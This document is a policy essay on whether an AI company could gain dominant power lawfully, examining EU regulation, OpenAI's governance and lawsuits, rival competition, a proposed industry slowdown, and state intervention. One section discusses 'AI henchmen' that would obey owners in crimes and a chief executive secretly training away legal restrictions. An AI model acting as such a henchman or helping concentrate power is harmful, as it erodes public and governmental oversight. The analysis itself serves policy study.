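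The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Ball criticises such thresholds because they date quickly, and some failed to cover newer models that reason at length, even though those models were among the best available. He would regulate the company instead, including its internal practices and the models it never releases. That would fit lawful accumulation better, because power belongs to the company rather than to any one model.

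These laws weaken the claim that a company can do as it likes until it commits an offence. But they are meant to protect consumers, smaller businesses and public safety, and a company could obey all of them and still become the only supplier a government trusts. The Digital Markets Act's list of services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such, so it is uncertain how much of an AI company's business the Act covers.

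The Commission has also fined companies far less than it could. Its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple, about 0.15% of its annual revenue, and €200 million for Meta. After repeated violations, the Commission can ban a company from buying others or break it up, but it has not tested these powers against an American company on which European governments depend.

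### Control from inside the company

Some AI companies gave outsiders a legal right to restrain their executives. This could be a better check than criminal law, because a board can dismiss a chief executive without proving he broke the law.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business in November 2023, when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes the dismissal as a response to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board.

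The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled it, but it could not run a company without staff. Besides loyalty, many employees had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares at a high price. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, a walkout would have mattered less. That could have helped either the board or Altman, depending on whose orders the systems followed.

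OpenAI then planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had a say because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. In October 2025, they allowed a revised plan in which the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits.

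The attorneys general attached conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release. The foundation also received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

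This is one of the better examples of the law restraining a company that no court had found guilty of anything. A change to a charity's assets prompted officials to act, and they got real concessions. But OpenAI got most of what it wanted, including an end to the caps on investors' profits. The foundation's board and the company's board began with nearly the same members, so the members were mostly supervising themselves. None of the conditions limits how large or influential OpenAI may become.

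Elon Musk asked a court to go much further, and few lawsuits could take so much power from the leaders of an AI company. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

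In May 2026, a jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

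Deadlines for lawsuits help a company that gains power slowly. At each stage, a potential plaintiff may think the change is too small to sue over, and by the time the total effect is obvious, it may be too late to sue over the early steps. Deadlines exist because memories fade and businesses need to know where they stand, so courts are unlikely to abandon them for AI companies.

Anthropic chose a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They can therefore replace the directors, who appoint the chief executive. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and it has not been tested by a crisis comparable to OpenAI's. The trustees are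 also responsible for keeping Anthropic to its mission, so they might approve of its growing influence if they believed that the world was safer with Anthropic in the lead.

### How the law protects earlier gains

Unlike a coup plotter, who would have to resist the courts to keep stolen power, a company that gained its power lawfully can also ask the courts to protect that power.

Property rights are the clearest example. If the government took over an AI company, the Constitution would require it to pay a fair price. At $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic was aiming for, that price would be about a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year. The president also cannot simply seize a business. When Harry Truman took control of the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised it.

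Contracts protect a company more against private customers leaving than against the federal government leaving. A bank that signed a ten-year agreement may have to pay heavily to end it early. Federal agencies can usually end a contract whenever they choose, and pay only for work already done and some of the costs of stopping. So if an agency keeps a supplier it distrusts, the reason is more likely to be the lack of a replacement than the contract.

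Free speech protects a company's influence over opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company is expressing itself when it decides which posts to show its users. An AI company could argue that it does the same when it decides what political views its chatbot defends, and that a law requiring neutrality would be unconstitutional. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

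A new law also could not send executives to prison for lobbying or contracts that were legal at the time, because the Constitution forbids Congress to make conduct criminal after it has happened. Congress could still regulate the company, tax it, or order it to sell part of its business. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. That decision relied on national security and foreign control, so it may not help much against an American company, but it shows that companies are not fully protected from such laws.

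When a company accumulates power lawfully, the law that sceptics expect to punish it therefore partly protects it instead. Most of these protections are worth keeping, because they also stop a government from seizing a newspaper or ruining a business that supports the opposition.

### Whether a company could stay within the law

Sceptics can reply that nobody accumulates that much power without breaking some law. A company that grows for 15 years has thousands of employees, deals with dozens of legal systems and faces constant temptations to cut corners. Prosecutors could charge it with fraud even if it never attempted a coup.

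The case of Sam Bankman-Fried supports the sceptics. As head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he was one of the largest political donors in the 2022 elections and had easy access to regulators and members of Congress. When FTX collapsed that November, it emerged that he had taken billions of dollars from his customers. Prosecutors charged him within weeks, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His political connections did not protect him. But he lost his power when the money ran out, before he was arrested, and an AI company with real revenue would not fall that way.

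Breaking the law is much less dangerous to a company that can pay for it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded millions of pirated books. This was a record for a copyright case, but it amounts to less than a week's sales at the company's October 2026 revenue. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

The strength of the sceptics' argument depends on the remedy, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of committing a serious breach that a court later punishes. The chance of at least one such breach in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which would support the sceptics. But if only one punishment in five takes away power as well as money, the chance of a breach that leads to a loss of power is 2% a year and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, over ten years.

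The courts may also be too slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and the judge did not enter a final judgment until December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. A company whose revenue doubled every year would be about 36 times as large by the end of a case that long. AI companies may not grow that fast for so long, but the judge's remedy would still address the market as it was five years earlier.

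Courts have broken up very powerful companies. Standard Oil lost its case in 1911 and was split into 34 companies, and AT&T gave up its local telephone business in 1984 after a lawsuit that began in 1974. These cases show that courts can act against a company while it is still gaining power, or at least before its position becomes permanent. But by 1911 Standard Oil had dominated American oil refining for about 30 years, and the breakup made John D. Rockefeller richer because shares in the separate companies rose in value.

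The threat of a case may matter more than the verdict. A company that fears an antitrust suit may avoid exclusive contracts, keep its executives out of dubious meetings and leave a competitor in business. The law then slows the lawful accumulation of power without preventing it. This is probably the best remaining version of the sceptics' argument, but it holds only while executives expect officials to enforce the law.

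### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when the person in charge orders them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their owner wanted and be better than human criminals at not getting caught. Human employees have a reason to refuse to carry out a crime because they can go to prison for it. An AI system has no such reason unless someone builds it in, so the law would have to treat it as having legal duties of its own.

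Law-following AI would be most useful against a coup. It would restore some of the resistance that disappears when AI replaces soldiers and officials, especially if a government refused to use any other kind of AI in its army and civil service. Even against a coup, though, laws are often unclear, somebody has to decide which interpretation the AI follows, and a chief executive with enough control over training could secretly remove the restriction. Davidson's example of robots that obey only the president is a particular problem for the proposal, because that arrangement might be legal.

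A law-following AI would not stop a company from accumulating power lawfully. It would have no legal reason to refuse to draft a discount for a ministry that signs for ten years, find the senators most likely to block a bill, or plan the replacement of 5,000 employees. If the company persuaded Congress to change a rule, the AI would follow the new one.

Training AI systems to refuse illegal acts might make the lawful route to power easier to follow. A company staffed by such systems would pay fewer bribes, sign fewer illegal contracts and destroy fewer documents, because the systems doing the work would object. That would be good for its customers and competitors, but it would also give prosecutors fewer chances to intervene while the company was still gaining power. Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse anything that concentrates power too much, whether or not it is legal,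 but they would then have to decide how much power is too much for their own companies.

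## Whether rival companies would stop it

Prosecutors can act only after a company breaks the law, but competitors can take its business even if it never does. Competition is therefore a more promising check than prosecution on a company that gains power lawfully.

Rivals can hold a company back by matching its technology, by winning its customers, or by opposing it politically through lobbying, lawsuits and complaints to regulators. Only political opposition requires a rival to notice a particular contract, merger or bill and decide to fight it. Companies copy each other's advances and court each other's customers because it is profitable, whether or not they suspect a power grab. The argument that rivals would stop a power grab may therefore hold even when a company gains power slowly and lawfully, provided that its rivals remain close competitors.

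### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and tracks which model has the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for nearly as long. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

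These figures make the lead look less stable than it was, because they count models instead of companies, and the next leading model often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. Judging by the scores and release dates in Epoch's data, OpenAI had the top model for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, with Google apparently taking the lead twice.

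The small size of the lead supports the sceptics better than the changes in who leads. In June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Anthropic's model was still better at software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead is worth about seven weeks of progress.

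The lead became more contested in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses different tests, gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Astra 57 and Google's best model 50. Google then took the lead on that index with Gemini 4 Carbon, until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Since September, three companies have led at least one of the two indexes.

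Behind them are the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best come from China.

| Models that trail | How far behind the best closed or American models |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models, overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

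Epoch AI's four-month figure corresponds to an average gap of eight points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, and Epoch AI has recorded no Chinese model at the frontier since 2023. The true gap may be larger. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that most of it used private questions or answers, the open-weight models' deficit grew from 3 points to 12. Their developers may have tuned them to the public tests, or the new tests may cover work that these models do badly.

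A free model several months old still limits what a company can charge for routine work. It offers less protection if the leading company's advantage is in hacking or strategy, where a customer or government may need the best system available.

Leaderboards also provide little information about models that companies keep to themselves. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In late November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards. Many employees at both companies think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). If companies hold back more of their best work, one could gain a dangerous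 lead unnoticed, as Stix and colleagues feared.

### Winning customers

Customers have moved between AI companies on a large scale. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion, less than a fifth of OpenAI's. By late 2026, the latest figures were $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. The two companies account for cloud sales differently, which probably exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but OpenAI has clearly lost a large head start.

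Business usage shifted in the same direction. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. These estimates deserve some suspicion because they come from an investor, and they are a year old, but they fit the later revenue figures.

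None of this required anyone to recognise a threat to democracy. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, but most of Anthropic's customers probably just wanted a model that was good at programming.

However, customers can leave only if their contracts and systems allow it. Suppose every customer signs for five years and a fifth of contracts come up for renewal each year. A rival whose model is the best for only seven weeks could then compete for less than 3% of the market in that time. Long contracts could let a company keep most of its customers through several changes in who has the best model, even if every customer chose rationally.

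Anthropic's success also shows that competition can replace one dominant company with another. The public's protection is the chance that a rival will overtake Anthropic too, and that chance depends on the rival having enough money, chips and skilled staff.

### Rivals as political opponents

Rivals are more likely to fight a company politically when it gets something they cannot have. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software shut out competitors. This exclusive deal was an obvious trigger because xAI knew what it was losing and whom to blame.

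A gradual rise gives rivals fewer occasions to resist. A rival will rarely sue over one more government contract, and may prefer to bid for the next one. If a new rule helps every AI company, none of them has a commercial reason to oppose it. Competitors do sometimes fund opposing sides, as they did through super PACs in the 2026 elections, but disagreeing over regulation does not make them reliable defenders of the public.

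### If one company automated its research first

The strongest reason to doubt that rivals will stay close is that AI may soon do most AI research. The first company to reach that point could use its improved models to make further improvements. 80,000 Hours thinks that company might gain a lasting lead if its competitors started far enough behind or if the initial boost was big enough.

A short lead might not become a long one. Suppose a company automates its research seven weeks before its closest rival and then progresses five times as fast as before. In those seven weeks, it would make 35 weeks' worth of ordinary progress, or about nine points on Epoch's index. That is slightly more than the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026. If the rival then automated its research and reached the same speed, the gap would stop growing.

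The gap would keep growing if research kept accelerating. In a simple model, *E* is all the research effort so far, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and *A* = *E*^*r*. If AI systems do all the research, and better software lets a company run proportionally more of them, then *E* grows at a rate proportional to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *E*^(*r* − 1). If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If *r* is less than 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and growth slows. Estimates of *r* for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1.

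There is some evidence that the feedback has started. Amodei claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, and OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". But both claims come from companies with an interest in seeming advanced, and writing code is only part of research, which also involves choosing what to test and working out what the results mean.

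The best evidence against a strong effect so far is that the highest score on Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024. If AI help had made research several times faster, the line should probably have become steeper, especially since companies were also spending much more on computing. However, a point on the index may take more work at the top of the scale than lower down, so a straight line could hide some acceleration.

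Epoch also tested whether six AI models could do 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart's answer was "not yet". The test did not cover training frontier models, so it is better evidence about the limits of general automation than about a possible feedback loop inside an AI company.

Several things could help rivals catch up. Automated researchers need chips to run experiments, so a leading company with a million of them and too few chips would leave most of them waiting. Staff change jobs and take ideas with them, and competitors can learn from a product's answers once it is on sale. 80,000 Hours adds that progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on letting models think for longer, which could allow more companies to compete at the frontier.

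The sceptics' argument therefore holds for a single company on the lawful route, at least for now. A company that needs ten years to make governments depend on it must spend much of that time either staying ahead of well-funded competitors or keeping its customers after falling behind. No AI company has done this yet. But the argument would fail quickly if one company's automated research moved far ahead of its rivals'. Past changes in which company led would then be weak evidence that rivals could catch up, because they happened while humans still directed the research.

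### Why a few companies organise more easily than the public

Competitors who prevent each other from dominating may still want the same things from government. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group like this has an advantage in pursuing a shared interest. People who share an interest may not act on it, because each would benefit from a successful campaign even without helping to pay for it. This temptation to free-ride is usually stronger in a large group, where one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

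If a tax rule saved five AI companies $2 billion a year each at the public's expense, any one of them could pay for a $50 million lobbying campaign alone and still come out far ahead. In a country of 130 million households, the combined $10 billion would cost each household about $77 a year. Very few people would spend a week fighting over $77, and most would never hear of the rule.

Olson's argument explains why the industry may win on obscure questions, but it does not imply that the public will always lose. Voting takes little effort, and a politician or campaign group can gain from drawing attention to an issue. Other industries are organised too. Banks and hospitals that buy AI would resist a rule that made it more expensive, and publishers have fought AI companies over copyright. AI companies might also disagree among themselves about who should benefit most.

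### When a leading company gains political protection

The industry may not stay evenly divided, because political influence can help a company that is already ahead. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which market power leads to political power, which leads to more market power. Callander thinks standard economic models miss this because they ignore the political influence a dominant firm gains (Stanford GSB, 2023).

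In an earlier version of the paper, by Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021), two firms compete, and the one with better technology decides in each period whether to invest in improving it. A policymaker then decides whether to impose a minimum technology standard that only the leader can meet. The standard shuts the other firm out of the market, so that firm also stops catching up. In return, the protected firm gives the policymaker a share of its gains. The model doesn't specify whether this is a bribe or something legal, such as campaign support.

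The payment is

ρ × (monopoly profit − profit with competition),

where ρ is the policymaker's share. If the leader would earn $100 million as a monopolist and $60 million with a competitor, protection is worth $40 million, and a policymaker with a quarter share receives $10 million. Suppose better technology then raises these profits to $110 million and $90 million. The leader has become so strong that competition barely hurts it, protection is worth only $20 million, and the policymaker's share falls to $5 million.

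This limits how much the firm and the policymaker can keep helping each other. A policymaker who looks ahead will sometimes withdraw protection and let the weaker firm catch up, so that the leader needs her again. The paper calls this "managed competition". The leader can foresee this, so it stops improving its technology just before it would lose protection. The usual result is a protected monopoly with stagnant technology, so the policymaker's selfish interest in competition does customers little good.

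The result changes if the excluded firm would eventually leave the market. The policymaker then has to let it compete from time to time to keep it there, and the leader invests more. The weaker firm eventually leaves anyway, and the winner has excellent technology, no competitors and no further need for protection. An outsider might conclude that it had earned its position purely on merit, although political favours had helped it throughout and luck may have given it the first small lead. Foarta and colleagues emphasise this point, which is relevant to any AI company that defends its dominance by citing the quality of its product.

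The minimum standard in the model resembles a safety rule that only the biggest AI companies can afford to follow. But the model has two firms and no voters, and it assumes that the policymaker wants only a share of the profits. It also leaves out the disasters that real safety rules may prevent. AI companies are still investing heavily, so the stagnation the model predicts has not happened.

The limit on the leader's power also depends on two assumptions that AI might undermine. The first is that the weaker firm can catch up for free whenever the policymaker lets it compete, which would be untrue if automated research had put the leader too far ahead to catch. The second is that the policymaker can withdraw protection without harming herself, which might be untrue if her government relied on the leader's systems.

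### Companies that own parts of their rivals

Some competitors have a financial interest in each other's success. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic. Microsoft, which owns more than a quarter of OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The chip maker Nvidia agreed at the same time to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

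A company that owns a stake in a rival gains slightly less from taking that rival's customers. If Google takes business from Anthropic that is worth $100 million in profit, a 14% stake means Google loses $14 million of the gain. It still comes out $86 million ahead, so it should keep competing. The effect would be more serious if the stakes grew or brought control over decisions, but Google's stake carried no votes.

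These investments have also created competition. Anthropic could hardly have challenged OpenAI without billions of dollars from Google and Amazon. But the investments mean that a few large companies profit whichever developer wins, and that a cloud company may learn a lot about the plans of a developer it competes with. They also give investors a common interest in government policies that benefit the whole industry.

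Leading developers have so far mostly bought suppliers and start-ups rather than merging with each other. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors, and hired its chief executive. Some of those competitors then reduced their business with Scale. Such a deal can hurt rivals by taking away a shared supplier, but Scale's customers could find others. A merger between two of the top three developers would weaken the sceptics' argument much more, because customers would lose one of very few alternatives at the frontier.

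### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for rival companies to slow down together so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

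Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law because customers get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to show that these statements amount to an agreement. Class actions like this one are one answer to Olson's problem, because lawyers can hope to earn a fee by combining millions of small losses that nobody would sue over alone.

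The companies went further on 30 November. Amodei suggested that Congress consider independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

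The companies may genuinely want restraint. Each fears that it will fall behind if it slows down alone, so it asks for a rule that binds everyone. There is evidence that the fear of AI is sincere. Axios reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he thought both companies were gambling with people's lives.

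Amodei's pause would also be an odd way to protect the leading company. At 14 points a year, the frontier normally moves by 2.3 to 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days, which is more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in September. A competitor could use the pause to catch up, and the rule would directly slow the feedback loop that might otherwise let one company get far ahead of its rivals.

The other reading is that the rules would protect companies that are already big. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. He argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. Legislators could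 avoid this by exempting small developers, but some small models might be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

An agreement could also make the leading companies more profitable, even if it kept nobody out. Each now spends heavily on training because the others do. If they all trained less often, they could save money and keep selling their existing models. Customers would bear some of the burden of the added safety because models would improve more slowly, and the companies would benefit whether or not they intended to.

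Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of publicly asking for one thing while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios. Those efforts are a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to binding rules, though a company can support a federal rule and honestly object to a particular state bill.

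Antitrust officials have been wary of giving the companies special treatment. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks legitimate cooperation on safety is already legal. Sharing information about a cyberattack is fairly easy to defend under existing guidance, but an agreement on when to release models, or how capable to make them, is much harder. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

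Both readings can be correct. An executive may sincerely fear disaster and also favour a solution that leaves his company among the few allowed to continue. Which effect is stronger would depend on details such as whether a public body or the companies set the pace, whether a new company can enter, and whether the limits cover models that a company uses only internally.

A well-designed pacing rule could make it less likely that one company takes over, because it would keep the leading companies close together. It could also make those companies more powerful as a group by giving them regular meetings, common rules and a shared role in advising the government. People might therefore disagree about the rule depending on whether they fear a single dominant company or an oligopoly.

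The sceptics' argument mostly fails when power goes to a small group of companies. Rivals have little reason to block gains they all share, and they can obtain many of these lawfully, including low taxes on automated work and favourable liability rules. In some cases, rivals even help a company gain power, because having several strong competitors helps each one deny in court that it has a monopoly and can reassure politicians that the market is working.

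Competition among the companies would still push prices down and leave customers with more of AI's benefits, so the group would be less rich than a single monopolist. The American companies also have foreign competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the United States cannot pause because China won't, and a Chinese developer seven months behind would limit how long an American group could slow down or overcharge. But the US government could ban Chinese models for security reasons, and American companies could use the fear of China to ask for lighter regulation and more public support.

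## Whether the state would step in

Unlike a competitor, a government can tax an AI company, regulate it, refuse to buy from it, break it up or send police to its offices. Sceptics argue that no state would let a company grow until it rivalled the state's authority, because the people who run governments would fight to stay in charge.

The argument that the state would step in assumes that a government is both able and willing to stop a company. In a coup, the government would almost certainly be willing, since the people in office would be fighting for their jobs and perhaps their freedom. When a company gains power slowly and lawfully, a government may go many years with the ability to stop it but never decide to, and by then may no longer be able to manage without the company.

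### What a government could do

At present, the American government could stop any AI company. Anthropic's annualised revenue is less than 2% of the federal government's, and the company has no army, no courts and no power to tax. The company would also find it hard to hide because, as Barnett points out, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. A government could also put pressure on a developer's suppliers, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs.

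Most other governments have much less leverage. A small country can ban a chatbot or refuse to buy it, but it cannot break up a company in California or cut off its supply of chips.

Even a strong government can't step in unless it knows what companies are doing. Barnett recommends that developers report their systems' capabilities, their hardware and any incidents, and suggests that inspectors could work permanently inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Otherwise, he warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. His concern is safety, but the same reports would show officials how far ahead a company was.

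### Why small steps may draw no response

An example with invented numbers shows why a government might not use its power. Suppose each step in a company's rise does 1 unit of harm to the public's control over its government, and stopping the company does 3 units of harm through lawsuits, disruption and lost investment. An official who judges each step separately will never intervene, however many steps there are, because stopping the company always does more harm than a single step.

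An official who adds the steps together sees *n* units of harm after *n* steps. If intervening would undo all of that harm and its drawbacks still equalled 3 units, it would become worthwhile at step 4. But the drawbacks would probably grow as more agencies built their work around the company's systems. At step *n*, they would equal 3 + 0.5(*n* − 1) if they grew by 0.5 with each step, or *n* + 2 if they grew by 1.

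| Step | Total harm so far | Cost if it stays at 3 | Cost if it rises by 0.5 a step | Cost if it rises by 1 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 7.5 | 12 |

Intervention becomes worthwhile at step 6 with the slower rise, but never with the faster rise, because its cost is then always 2 units more than the harm.

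That last result depends on counting only the harm already done. An official who was sure that the company would take ten steps should stop it at the first, because she would spend 3 units to prevent 10. But she can't be sure. Suppose the company will take all ten steps with probability *q* and will otherwise stop after one. Acting at once then prevents 10*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 9*q*, units of harm on average. This exceeds 3 only if *q* is above 2/9, or about 22%.

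Few officials would put the chance that high for a company that had just won its first big contract, and they would usually be right. A government that stopped every company that might one day become too powerful would destroy many useful businesses to prevent a rare disaster.

The steps also do some good. A ministry that buys a capable AI system may answer the public's letters faster, and the minister who signed the contract can take the credit before the next election. The harm comes later and affects everybody a little, so few people will blame her for it.

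Elected leaders have used small steps in this way. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) draws on sixteen cases in which elected rulers weakened the checks on their own power. Haggard attributes this to polarisation, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of the abuses, which divided and disoriented the opposition. A company has no legislature to control, so it would need more help from politicians than those rulers did.

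### Agreeing where the line is

Even if officials and citizens all want to stop a company, each may wait for the others to act first. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. His model concerns the power of the state, not of companies, because he wanted to explain why rulers ever respect citizens' rights. In its basic form, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one of them. If both resist an abuse, the ruler loses power. If only one resists, it fails and ends up worse off than if it had not resisted.

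Suppose an abuse takes 10 units from its victims, and each group that resists loses 2. The victims should resist if they think the chance that the other group will join them is more than one in five, since a fifth of 10 is 2. The other group has lost nothing yet, so it has a reason to resist only if it fears being the next victim or expects the first group to return the favour. A ruler can therefore abuse one group and share the proceeds with the other.

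Weingast concludes that democracy is stable only when politicians have an interest in respecting its limits. They will respect them if they expect citizens to resist violations together, which citizens can do only if they agree on what counts as a violation. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this reasoning to law in general. People who punish an offender together, for instance by refusing to deal with him, need a clear, stable and public standard of what deserves punishment and an institution that can explain how it applies. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* similarly lists sufficiently clear public limits on a ruler's authority among the conditions for a constitution that enforces itself.

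When soldiers surround a parliament in a coup, each official can see the danger and knows that the others see it too. But nobody has said which government contract would give an AI company too much power, so a minister who refuses to renew one on those grounds can't count on her colleagues to do the same. Her refusal may only leave her department with a worse system.

Competitors could raise the alarm, but people have reason to doubt them. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Miller in which an opposition party can urge the public to rise up against a leader who is subverting democracy. The party would take office if the leader fell, so it is tempted to raise false alarms, and the public has to allow for that. An AI company that warns about a competitor's growing influence has the same credibility problem, so a warning from an auditor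 with nothing to gain would be more convincing.

Coordination is less of a problem for a government than for the citizens in Weingast's model, because a government has a chain of command. A president can order agencies to drop a supplier without waiting for anyone to agree. Congress finds it much harder to act because of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

Legislators can also set a limit where none exists. They could bar any company from supplying more than 40% of the AI systems in any ministry. A share of 41% would not be much more dangerous than 39%, but everybody would know when a company had exceeded the limit. The EU's size thresholds for "gatekeepers" work roughly this way. Such a limit would be easiest to set before any company was near it, because no company would yet have much to lose.

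### What models of backsliding add

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how a series of small steps can lead to catastrophe when the people who will suffer could have reacted in time. They study backsliding, in which a government takes every opportunity to make it harder for citizens to remove it democratically. In their account, voters see what is happening and sometimes choose to let it continue.

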